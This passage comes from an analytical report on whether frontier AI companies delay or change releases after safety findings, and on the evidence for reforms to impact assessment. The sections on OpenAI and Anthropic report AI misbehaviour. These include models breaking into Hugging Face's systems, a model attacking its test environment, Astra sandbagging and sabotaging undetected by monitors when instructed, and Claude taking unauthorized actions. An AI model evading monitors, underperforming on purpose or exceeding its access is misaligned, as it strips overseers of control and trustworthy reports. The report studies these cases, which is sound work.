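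OpenAI has also put speed ahead of warnings that no threshold covered. Executives told two worried employees that testing had to move as fast as possible, and in 2025 the company launched an update to GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts. A company can do this without breaking its own rules if they do not specify which warnings must delay a launch.

### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute's index for summer 2026 grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside specialists in AI and its governance then gave grades from A to F against fixed standards. Each graded only the domains they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator.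 The institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The companies did worst on plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, where the top grade was a D+.

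The index gave Anthropic the best grade for its safety framework even though the company had dropped its pause commitment in February, but it also recommends that Anthropic reverse that change. The two judgements are compatible because Anthropic's framework is more detailed than its competitors', and a detailed framework can still leave a company free to go ahead.

A study of twelve companies' frameworks from December 2025 gave seven of them a score of zero for internal audit. Those seven companies may still have internal auditors, but their frameworks give outsiders no reason to think that anyone is checking.

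The index and the study both grade documents and disclosures more than conduct. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful and cannot see, for example, how much companies spend protecting their models from theft. A company that published a strict rule and secretly ignored it could therefore score higher than a careful company that published nothing. Amodei has conceded a similar point about Anthropic's own long reports, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

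The index also came too early to cover the most important evidence. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the institute, all of them made this conditional on other companies stopping too, and none promised to move first. Within three months after the index's cut-off date, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work without any agreement that others would do the same.

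### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI had two reasons to slow down that summer. Its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and its next major model, Astra, which had no part in the break-in, was proving extremely good at hacking.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using internet tools, then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
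| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run it had paused |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

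The rating is based partly on work with human experts, in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and turned them into a working attack. If someone opened a single file in the browser, the attacker could run commands on that person's computer. In a separate automated test, Astra found two more previously unknown flaws and used them to complete its task.

OpenAI's framework required safeguards against both malicious users and the model itself. In tests with prompts designed to get round its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another OpenAI test, based on the Hugging Face incident, gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI added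 software that monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

These measures burdened both OpenAI and its customers. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. In mid-August, it was still holding up a significant number of projects until they met the new security rules. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI warned the safeguards might interrupt harmless work, and accepted that the limits would hinder some people who repair software.

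This case is the best public evidence that a company will act on an unwelcome finding. OpenAI reached its preliminary conclusion one evening and announced it the next day, although the announcement was bound to delay a flagship product. It then roughly followed its framework, which required adequate safeguards during development as well as at release.

But only 27 days passed between that announcement and the release, and OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were good enough. It is also unclear how much of the slowdown was due to the finding. OpenAI later linked the two-week pause to the break-in, which was embarrassing enough that the company would have had to respond even if Astra had been bad at hacking.

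OpenAI released Astra despite a different finding. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model is harder to monitor than Sol, because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in tests undetected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without being caught by the company's internal monitors.

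OpenAI argues in its defence that these results come mostly from tests in which the model had instructions to hide, and that Astra otherwise respects restrictions better than Sol. In a replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is a reasonable defence, though monitoring was one of the safeguards the release depended on. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a Critical threshold for hacking ability but none for evading monitors. The company may have acted on the hacking result because a rule required it to, or because it considered hacking the greater danger.

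### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic also stopped some work after its own incidents that summer, though it had previously argued that safety did not require an immediate pause as long as it followed its safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It also suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before going back. Product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime. Most of the training had resumed by the start of September.

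On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. He said the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart; it would be half of a three-month lead.

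News reports differ on what Anthropic delayed for six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, says it was a release, while Lotz says it was training, which would normally delay the release too. The confusion may arise because Amodei mentioned other delays in the same essay. Anthropic had recently held back some launches because its misuse filters were not yet good enough for more capable models. It had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

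These other delays are better evidence than the six-week one, because in at least one of them Anthropic found a specific fault and waited. The six-week delay did not follow from a test result or a published threshold. Amodei said it could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January, but outsiders have no standard for judging that progress and cannot tell whether training would otherwise have started on time.

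Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do much damage. It does not show that they welcomed the delay, because other news may have affected the price. The essay announcing it also proposed new laws, and rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption. If the delay did please investors, it is a poor test of whether Anthropic would accept a loss for the sake of safety.

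The US military wanted unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and surveillance within the United States. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract as a result. According to The Next Web, the Pentagon also designated the company a supply chain risk in the same half-year. Anthropic kept to a stated limit on how customers may use its models despite these consequences, although it was not acting on a test result. The institute's reviewers still criticised its other military work.

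Some critics think the delays are too short to matter. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, whereas Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable. If Lifland is right, a six-week delay would show that Anthropic can stop for a while but would do little to reduce the risk.

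When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". The delays since then are some evidence against this, but a company could believe in a coordinated slowdown and still race until one exists.

### What insiders say

Employees know about findings that are never published in a system card, and some have concluded that their companies do not take these findings seriously enough. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Nolan reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke outside its headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted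 a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Amodei responds to such critics that a careful company at the frontier can raise standards across the industry.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

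On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

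People who resign in protest are not a fair sample of the staff, and "many" could mean dozens or hundreds at companies that employ thousands. The Axios report is also consistent with the companies behaving well, because the models that worried people had not been released. But it suggests that both companies will soon face more decisions like the one about Astra, and that some of the people closest to the evidence expect those decisions to be harder.

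### What separates the cases

Companies held back in some of these cases and retreated in others, and several conditions might explain the difference.

| Case | Recent incident | Rivals also slowing | New federal rules | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None cited | No | Looked unlikely | Dropped its pause commitment |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | None cited | No | Looked unlikely | Withheld Mythos Preview from the public |
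| OpenAI, August 2026 | Yes | Yes | Uncertain | Paused training and delayed parts of Astra's development and release |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Yes | Yes | Uncertain | Paused some training and tests |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Four months earlier | To some extent | Looked likely | Delayed training |

A recent incident is the most obvious explanation for the summer's pauses, and Amodei's account partly supports it. In September, he wrote that the past few months had convinced him that companies must slow down. Ball summarises his reasons as the Hugging Face incident and the growing use of AI to build better AI. The second reason would have existed without any accident.

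Pressure from staff may also help explain the pauses. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry thought the pauses were a direct result of the letter. Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses and wrote, "Next time let's do it proactively". Amodei says that safety practices help Anthropic recruit, and that rivals take an interest in a practice once candidates cite it as a reason for turning them down. A company that depends on a few hundred scarce researchers has good reason to listen to them. However, the letter and the incidents came within weeks of each other, so their effects cannot be separated.

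Companies may also hold back more readily when rivals do, because a pause then leaves them less far behind. Anthropic's reasoning in February implies this. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work that summer, but each had just had incidents of its own, so each might have paused regardless of what the other did.

By November, regulation looked much more likely. Johnson notes that voters' anger about AI had been a theme of the midterm elections, and that the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives had promised to make AI regulation a priority. A company that expects strict rules loses less by adopting some of them early, and may hope to influence the rest. But by then Anthropic was also a newly listed company and faced protesters and worried staff, and any of these could have mattered as much as the prospect of regulation.

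Between February and November, nearly all these conditions changed in the same direction, so the record cannot show which of them made companies more willing to stop. The most useful exception is April, when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview with no public accident, no sign of rivals slowing and little prospect of regulation. A company can evidently hold back a model without any of these. But the restriction brought Anthropic publicity and grateful partners, and the company launched a public version nine weeks later.

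The length of the delay would explain the cases about as well. OpenAI and Anthropic held back when that meant a delay of weeks, and Anthropic gave up a promise that could have stopped it indefinitely. Neither company has publicly abandoned a finished frontier model, or waited a year while a rival went ahead, because of a safety finding. Their willingness to wait six weeks is therefore weak evidence that they would wait much longer.

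Anthropic's decision in January will be informative if conditions have changed by then. For example, if a competitor releases a much stronger model over the new year and Anthropic still extends its delay, that would count against the idea that companies slow down only when rivals do. If Anthropic starts training on time, outsiders will learn less, because the security work may have gone well.

Every explanation also relies on a record that companies largely write themselves. If a developer overruled ten internal warnings last year and acted on two, the public might know only about the two it acted on.

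## Which changes to the process alter what gets released?

Organisations that want their reviews to have more influence on what they release can start them earlier, publish the results, bring in outsiders, give reviewers a veto or let software handle routine cases. To learn whether these changes work, researchers would have to compare projects that went through the changed process with similar projects that did not, and record what the organisation released and what harm followed. They have published almost no such comparisons for AI. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, small trials and older kinds of assessment.

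A large company with 200 new projects a year could run the comparison itself by randomly assigning half to a review at the concept stage and half to the usual review before launch. A year later, judges who don't know which group each project was in would compare the original plans with the finished products. 200 projects would be just enough to reliably detect an increase from 30% to 50% in the share that changed substantially. Effects on harm are much harder to detect. If 5% of projects seriously harm someone in their first year and early review halves that figure, the company would need about 1,800 projects to detect the difference.

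A frontier developer releases only a few major models a year, so it will never have hundreds of launches to study. It can study them one at a time, but several things usually change at once, as they did in the summer of 2026. Governments and large companies do have hundreds of ordinary systems, so the lack of evidence about ordinary harms is harder to excuse.

### Stanford's condition on research money

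The closest thing to a test is a Stanford University panel that reviews AI research for its effects on society, described by Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) in *Ethics and Society Review*. Ordinary research ethics boards protect the people who take part in a study and mostly ignore how the finished work might affect everyone else. At Stanford, applicants to a large AI grant programme also had to describe the risks their project posed to society and commit to ways of reducing them. Academics from several disciplines read each statement and could ask the applicants to improve it, and applicants received no money until this process was complete.

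The researchers surveyed and interviewed applicants after a year. Of those who responded, 58% felt the review had influenced the design of their project, though the sample was so small that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. All respondents were willing to submit future projects. The panel most often raised harms to minority groups, the need to include a wider range of people in the research, unrepresentative data, and dual use, meaning that someone could use the work to cause harm.

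This is encouraging, because academics could easily have treated the statement as one more form to fill in. But "influenced" may cover anything from a new research question to an extra paragraph, and there was no comparison group of unreviewed projects. The unanimous willingness to continue also suggests that the panel did not burden applicants much. A panel that regularly refused funding would probably be less popular and might prevent more harm.

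The scheme also combined early review, reviewers from outside the project, and funding that depended on the review, so the results cannot show which of these mattered. The funding condition did ensure that nobody skipped the review. A company could impose the same condition by withholding a project's next budget until the reviewers had finished. It could also send a random half of its projects to the panel and compare them with the rest, to provide the comparison the scheme lacked.

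### Canada's record

Canada's rules for automated decisions have applied to new federal systems since 2020, but departments started slowly. The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust* counted only two completed assessments. The public list had reached 18 by 2024, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*.

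The directive doesn't cover every use of AI, so eighteen assessments for hundreds of uses doesn't necessarily mean widespread non-compliance. It applies to systems that make or support decisions about someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as who gets a benefit or a government job. Software that only predicts how much fuel fishery patrol boats will need, an example from The Logic, makes no such decision. An auditor would need to know how many systems the directive covers to calculate a compliance rate.

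The government published a fuller list in November 2025. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) presents it as a way to inform the public and help departments avoid duplicating each other's work. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in the register, from 42 institutions, and found that departments use 86% of them internally, for efficiency. That figure doesn't show which systems need an assessment, since an official may use an internal tool to decide someone's benefit claim.

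An auditor would have to go through the 409 entries, identify the systems that support decisions about people, and look for each one's assessment on the government's open data site. The fields Das and colleagues describe include each system's purpose, users, developer and results, but not a link to its impact assessment. When the register was still a proposal, Scassa recommended adding such links in *Canada's proposed AI Register* and noted that only some of the assessments were on the site. Das and colleagues also criticise the register for leaving out the discretion and training of the officials who use the systems. They warn that it may offer "visibility without contestability", meaning that people can see a system but not challenge it.

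To get better information, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed in autumn 2024 that a senior official in each department sign a report confirming compliance with the directive before a system goes into use, and that the secretariat publish a yearly summary. Departments would also have to record complaints, unexpected effects and occasions when staff overrule the software, and use these records to correct faults. The records would be more informative than the signed reports, because a department can comply fully without changing anything about its system.

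The rules have at least made more of the process public. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed peer review and the timing of publication among the directive's problems. Departments must now publish a peer review, or a plain-language summary of it, before using a system at Level II or above. Officials told the World Privacy Forum that assessments improved when lawyers and subject specialists joined the IT staff who used to write them. Nearly half of the published assessments concerned the immigration department, so any general conclusion about Canada depends heavily on that department's practices.

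Unlike Canada, New Zealand relied on voluntary commitments when it gave its agencies a toolkit for algorithmic impact assessment in December 2023. Two years later, no agency had published an assessment, according to the blogger johnielb, and those that had adopted AI tools had assessed only privacy. The two countries differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that departments are more likely to publish assessments if they have to. None of these sources reports how many systems departments changed or abandoned because of an assessment, so Canada's record of completed paperwork provides little evidence about how assessments affect what departments release.

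### Why findings often lead nowhere

An assessment can be honest, complete and public and still have no effect on the product. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products with large language models, mostly other companies' models. Seventeen had trouble turning test results into improvements.

Some results were too vague to act on. One team had a young Black woman try its chatbot, and she found it patronising. The team believed her but couldn't tell from her comment whether to change the chatbot's tone, its persona or the length of its answers. Other results were precise but had too many possible causes. A low score might come from the wording of the instructions, the model, the software that finds documents for it, or a combination of these. One interviewee described having to build a separate set of tests just to locate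 the fault.

Another interviewee's team measured "groundedness", the extent to which a chatbot's answers are based on the customer's own documents. The interviewee asked what the team would do if the score was 0.5, and whether it would withdraw the product over bad scores, but said "no one answers". Someone at a different company said the typical reply to late findings is "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later".

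A team can decide whether to release a product without knowing why it scored badly, as long as it knows what score is too low. A hospital, for example, can refuse a cancer detector that misses too many tumours without finding out why it misses them. To repair a product, a team has to find the cause of the bad score, which may take weeks. Better diagnostic tools would help with that, but the groundedness team mainly needed to agree on a minimum score before anyone ran the test.

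One interviewee had a method that helped with both. The team lists what it does not want to happen, turns each item into a requirement, and links every test to a requirement. When a test fails, the team knows which requirement the product does not meet and can intervene at once. The method resembles a capability threshold, but on a much smaller scale and for ordinary faults.

The researchers recruited interviewees through professional networks, social media and conferences, so 17 out of 19 can't be read as a rate for the whole industry. But the difficulty is not limited to one kind of company, since the people interviewed, between February and May 2025, worked in fields as different as healthcare, law and car manufacturing.

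Privacy specialists have had longer to develop good practices, because European law has required assessments of high-risk data processing since 2018. Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 of them in 17 countries for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*. Twelve had no explicit criterion for judging whether an assessment was good enough. Several said organisations mostly carry out assessments as an afterthought. Of the 21 who discussed consulting the people whose data a system uses, 11 said this rarely or never happened.

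Follow-up was uneven too. Eleven participants discussed checking whether recommended safeguards had been put in place. Six said they follow up, but others had little or no view of what happened next, or took no part in it. One said that a project could go ahead while engineers were still working on its safeguards, as long as the organisation accepted and documented the risk. A consultant said that clients put the finished report aside and forget it.

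Many participants assign each safeguard to a particular person or team. This helps because the reviewer knows who to follow up with. But participants also complained that employees put their main jobs first, so a named owner probably needs scheduled time for the work and a manager who asks about the result.

Two participants described having the power to block work. One stops a project if the whole of it turns out to be high-risk, and the other blocks an activity instead of trying to trade its risks against other goals. Wairimu and colleagues do not report how often either has done so. They asked participants whether an assessment had led to changes in the system, but the paper gives no count of the answers. That count would have been the most useful figure in the study, even if participants had reason to exaggerate their influence.

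A Dutch adviser used the bargaining strength of large institutions to win the right to audit suppliers. Independent auditors could then check, for example, whether a supplier kept data longer than agreed. Audit rights are useful because a deployer often cannot change a product it buys. A small customer couldn't win these rights alone, but several hospitals or councils could negotiate together.

### A card instead of a report

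Some findings may have no effect because the people with authority never finish reading the report. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared a short, illustrated summary of a system's benefits, risks and safeguards with a full assessment report that had the same content.

The experiment had 235 participants in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. Each participant wrote two emails recommending or opposing an AI system, one using a card and the other using a report. The systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises customers' faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. Two of the researchers then rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

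| Group | Email quality, report | Email quality, card | Time, report | Time, card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

The gains in quality were large, and every group improved. Members of the public using the card wrote better emails than compliance experts using the report. This is good evidence that a shorter format helps people find and use the information in an assessment.

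However, the raters gave high marks to emails that made a specific recommendation and covered matters such as risks and safeguards. A card that sets these out in labelled boxes makes such an email easier to write. The ratings did not depend on whether the recommendation was right, and no committee acted on the emails. Some participants also found the card too simple for complex decisions. Even an executive who understood the risk from reading a card could still decide to launch the product.

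A card is best used as a cover page for the full report. A board that has to approve 30 systems in an afternoon will not read 30 full reports, and a clear page on each would at least make it harder for directors to claim later that they weren't told. Specialists still need the full report to check the card, because whoever writes the card decides which risks to leave out.

### Faster review by software

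Companies also have a practical reason to shorten reviews, since some that the Future of Privacy Forum consulted could not keep up with their own product teams. Drawing on internal documents, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for NPR in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* that Meta planned to go much further and automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Until then, human reviewers had to approve changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before they reached users.

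Under the new process, a product team completes a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision. The software identifies risks and sets requirements, and the team confirms before launch that it has met them. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still judge new and complex issues, and that it audited the software's decisions. But the documents showed that the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and the spread of violent content and falsehoods.

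A former Meta executive told NPR that launching more products faster, with less scrutiny, would create higher risks. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. The objection also applies to Canada's questionnaire, because software can apply the rules to a team's answers consistently but can't easily detect when the team has misunderstood its own product.

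In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in the organisation that reviews its products for risk. According to news reports, the company told staff that it needed fewer people in some areas because of its automated controls. The job cuts make the move to automation harder to reverse, because experienced reviewers who leave take their knowledge of past mistakes with them.

Automation could still improve safety if it gave the remaining reviewers more time for difficult cases. Suppose a company has 1,000 launches a month, of which 20 are seriously risky, and its overworked reviewers catch 16 of the 20. The company then uses software to approve 900 launches and send the other 100 to the reviewers, who have ten times as long for each and catch 95% of the risky ones they see. They will catch as many as before only if the software approves no more than three of the 20 risky launches.

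A company can measure this by having people review a random sample of the launches that the software approved, without telling them the software's decision. Meta may have had an even better way to measure it. According to NPR, its European headquarters was to keep control over decisions about products and data in the European Union. If this meant more human review there, Meta could have compared the same features inside and outside the EU. Others could have learned from the comparison only if Meta published the results, including unflattering ones.

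Judgements about severe risks are harder to put into a questionnaire. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could choose between safety research proposals as experts would. On 92 pairs of proposals, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

The best model got about 55 pairs right, where guessing would get 46, or 50%. A single model guessing at random would do that well about 4% of the time, but this was the best of several models, and the best of ten guessing at random would do that well about a third of the time. Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in November and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models scored near chance and one below it, so general improvements in AI had evidently not brought better judgement on this test.

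Choosing between research proposals is different from reviewing a product, and a model may do well at checking whether a team has completed every required test. The 77% for humans also shows that a single expert is often wrong. But a developer that wants software to decide whether a safety argument is convincing should first show that the software can do this. Using AI to help brainstorm risks is safer because a person can discard bad suggestions, and this help produced more plausible risks for a familiar product.

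### What environmental assessment adds

Governments have required environmental assessments for more than 50 years, so researchers have been able to study what they achieve. Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues (2004), in *The interminable issue of effectiveness*, concluded that assessments had only a limited role in decisions about project approval and design. The main reason was that assessments ran alongside these decisions without being closely connected to them. The privacy specialists who called assessment an afterthought described a similar problem.

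American law also leads agencies to change projects, an indirect effect that a count of cancelled projects would miss. The Council on Environmental Quality (2020), in *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines*, found that a full environmental impact statement took four and a half years on average. An agency can avoid writing one if a shorter assessment finds that the project will have no significant effect. Bradley Karkkainen (2002), in *Toward a Smarter NEPA*, argues that agencies therefore often add safeguards or alter a project until its effects are no longer significant.

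Karkkainen also complains that agencies seldom check afterwards whether the safeguards worked. The US Government Accountability Office (2014), in *Little Information Exists on NEPA Analyses*, found little data on the costs or benefits of the reviews, even after four decades. People who introduce AI assessments could avoid this gap by recording from the start the original plan, the changes and any later complaints.

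Staff inside the agencies gained influence in at least some cases. Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984) studied the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service, which both had to hire environmental analysts. The analysts' advice carried more weight because outside groups could challenge a bad assessment in court. An analyst could tell a manager that ignoring a problem might delay the project by years, a more persuasive argument than most AI ethics staff have had.

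Courts may not always play this role. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies' choices about what an environmental review should cover. Lawsuits will probably be less of a threat, and researchers may be able to observe whether agencies' own analysts lose influence as a result.

The comparison with AI is strongest on organisations' motives. In both fields, the people who want a project usually write its assessment, and they will do a lot to avoid delay. A demanding review for high-risk AI systems could therefore push teams towards safer designs if the only way to avoid the review is to change the system. If teams can also avoid it by describing the same system more favourably, many will do that instead. Under most AI rules, opponents cannot sue them for it.

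The comparison with motorways works less well for timing. A motorway needs a permit and stays in place once built, whereas most AI products need no permit, so there is no official decision for an assessment to inform, and the developer can change the product a week after launch. A review that took four and a half years would span several generations of models. AI regulators could adopt the right to challenge an inadequate assessment without making the process as long.

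### The evidence for each change

No change to the process is supported by strong evidence, defined here as a comparison that measured both releases and harm. In the table, "moderate" means the change has altered real projects in more than one setting, and "weak" means the support comes mainly from opinions, single cases or indirect measures.

| Change | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Funding or approval that depends on review | 58% of Stanford respondents said the review influenced their design, but there was no comparison group | Weak, though promising |
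| Named owner | Privacy specialists in the study by Wairimu and colleagues assign safeguards to particular people, but nobody has measured whether this gets them built | Weak |
| Power to block | US courts have halted projects with inadequate environmental statements; OpenAI's rule for Critical models helped to delay Astra; two privacy specialists say they stop high-risk projects | Moderate for delaying or changing projects, unknown for reducing harm |
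| Early review | Stanford's panel reviewed projects before funding; ethics staff and privacy specialists report that late findings are harder to act on | Weak, but the reasoning is sound |
| Publication | Canada's departments publish assessments and New Zealand's had not; a newspaper story helped to change San José's camera project | Moderate for producing documents, weak for changing systems |
| Outside review | The threat of lawsuits strengthened environmental analysts inside US agencies; a Dutch privacy adviser won audit rights over suppliers | Moderate where outsiders have legal or buying power, weak elsewhere |
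| Automation | Meta's software gives instant decisions; models did little better than chance on *TASTE*; no published study compares the resulting harm | Good for speed, none for safety |
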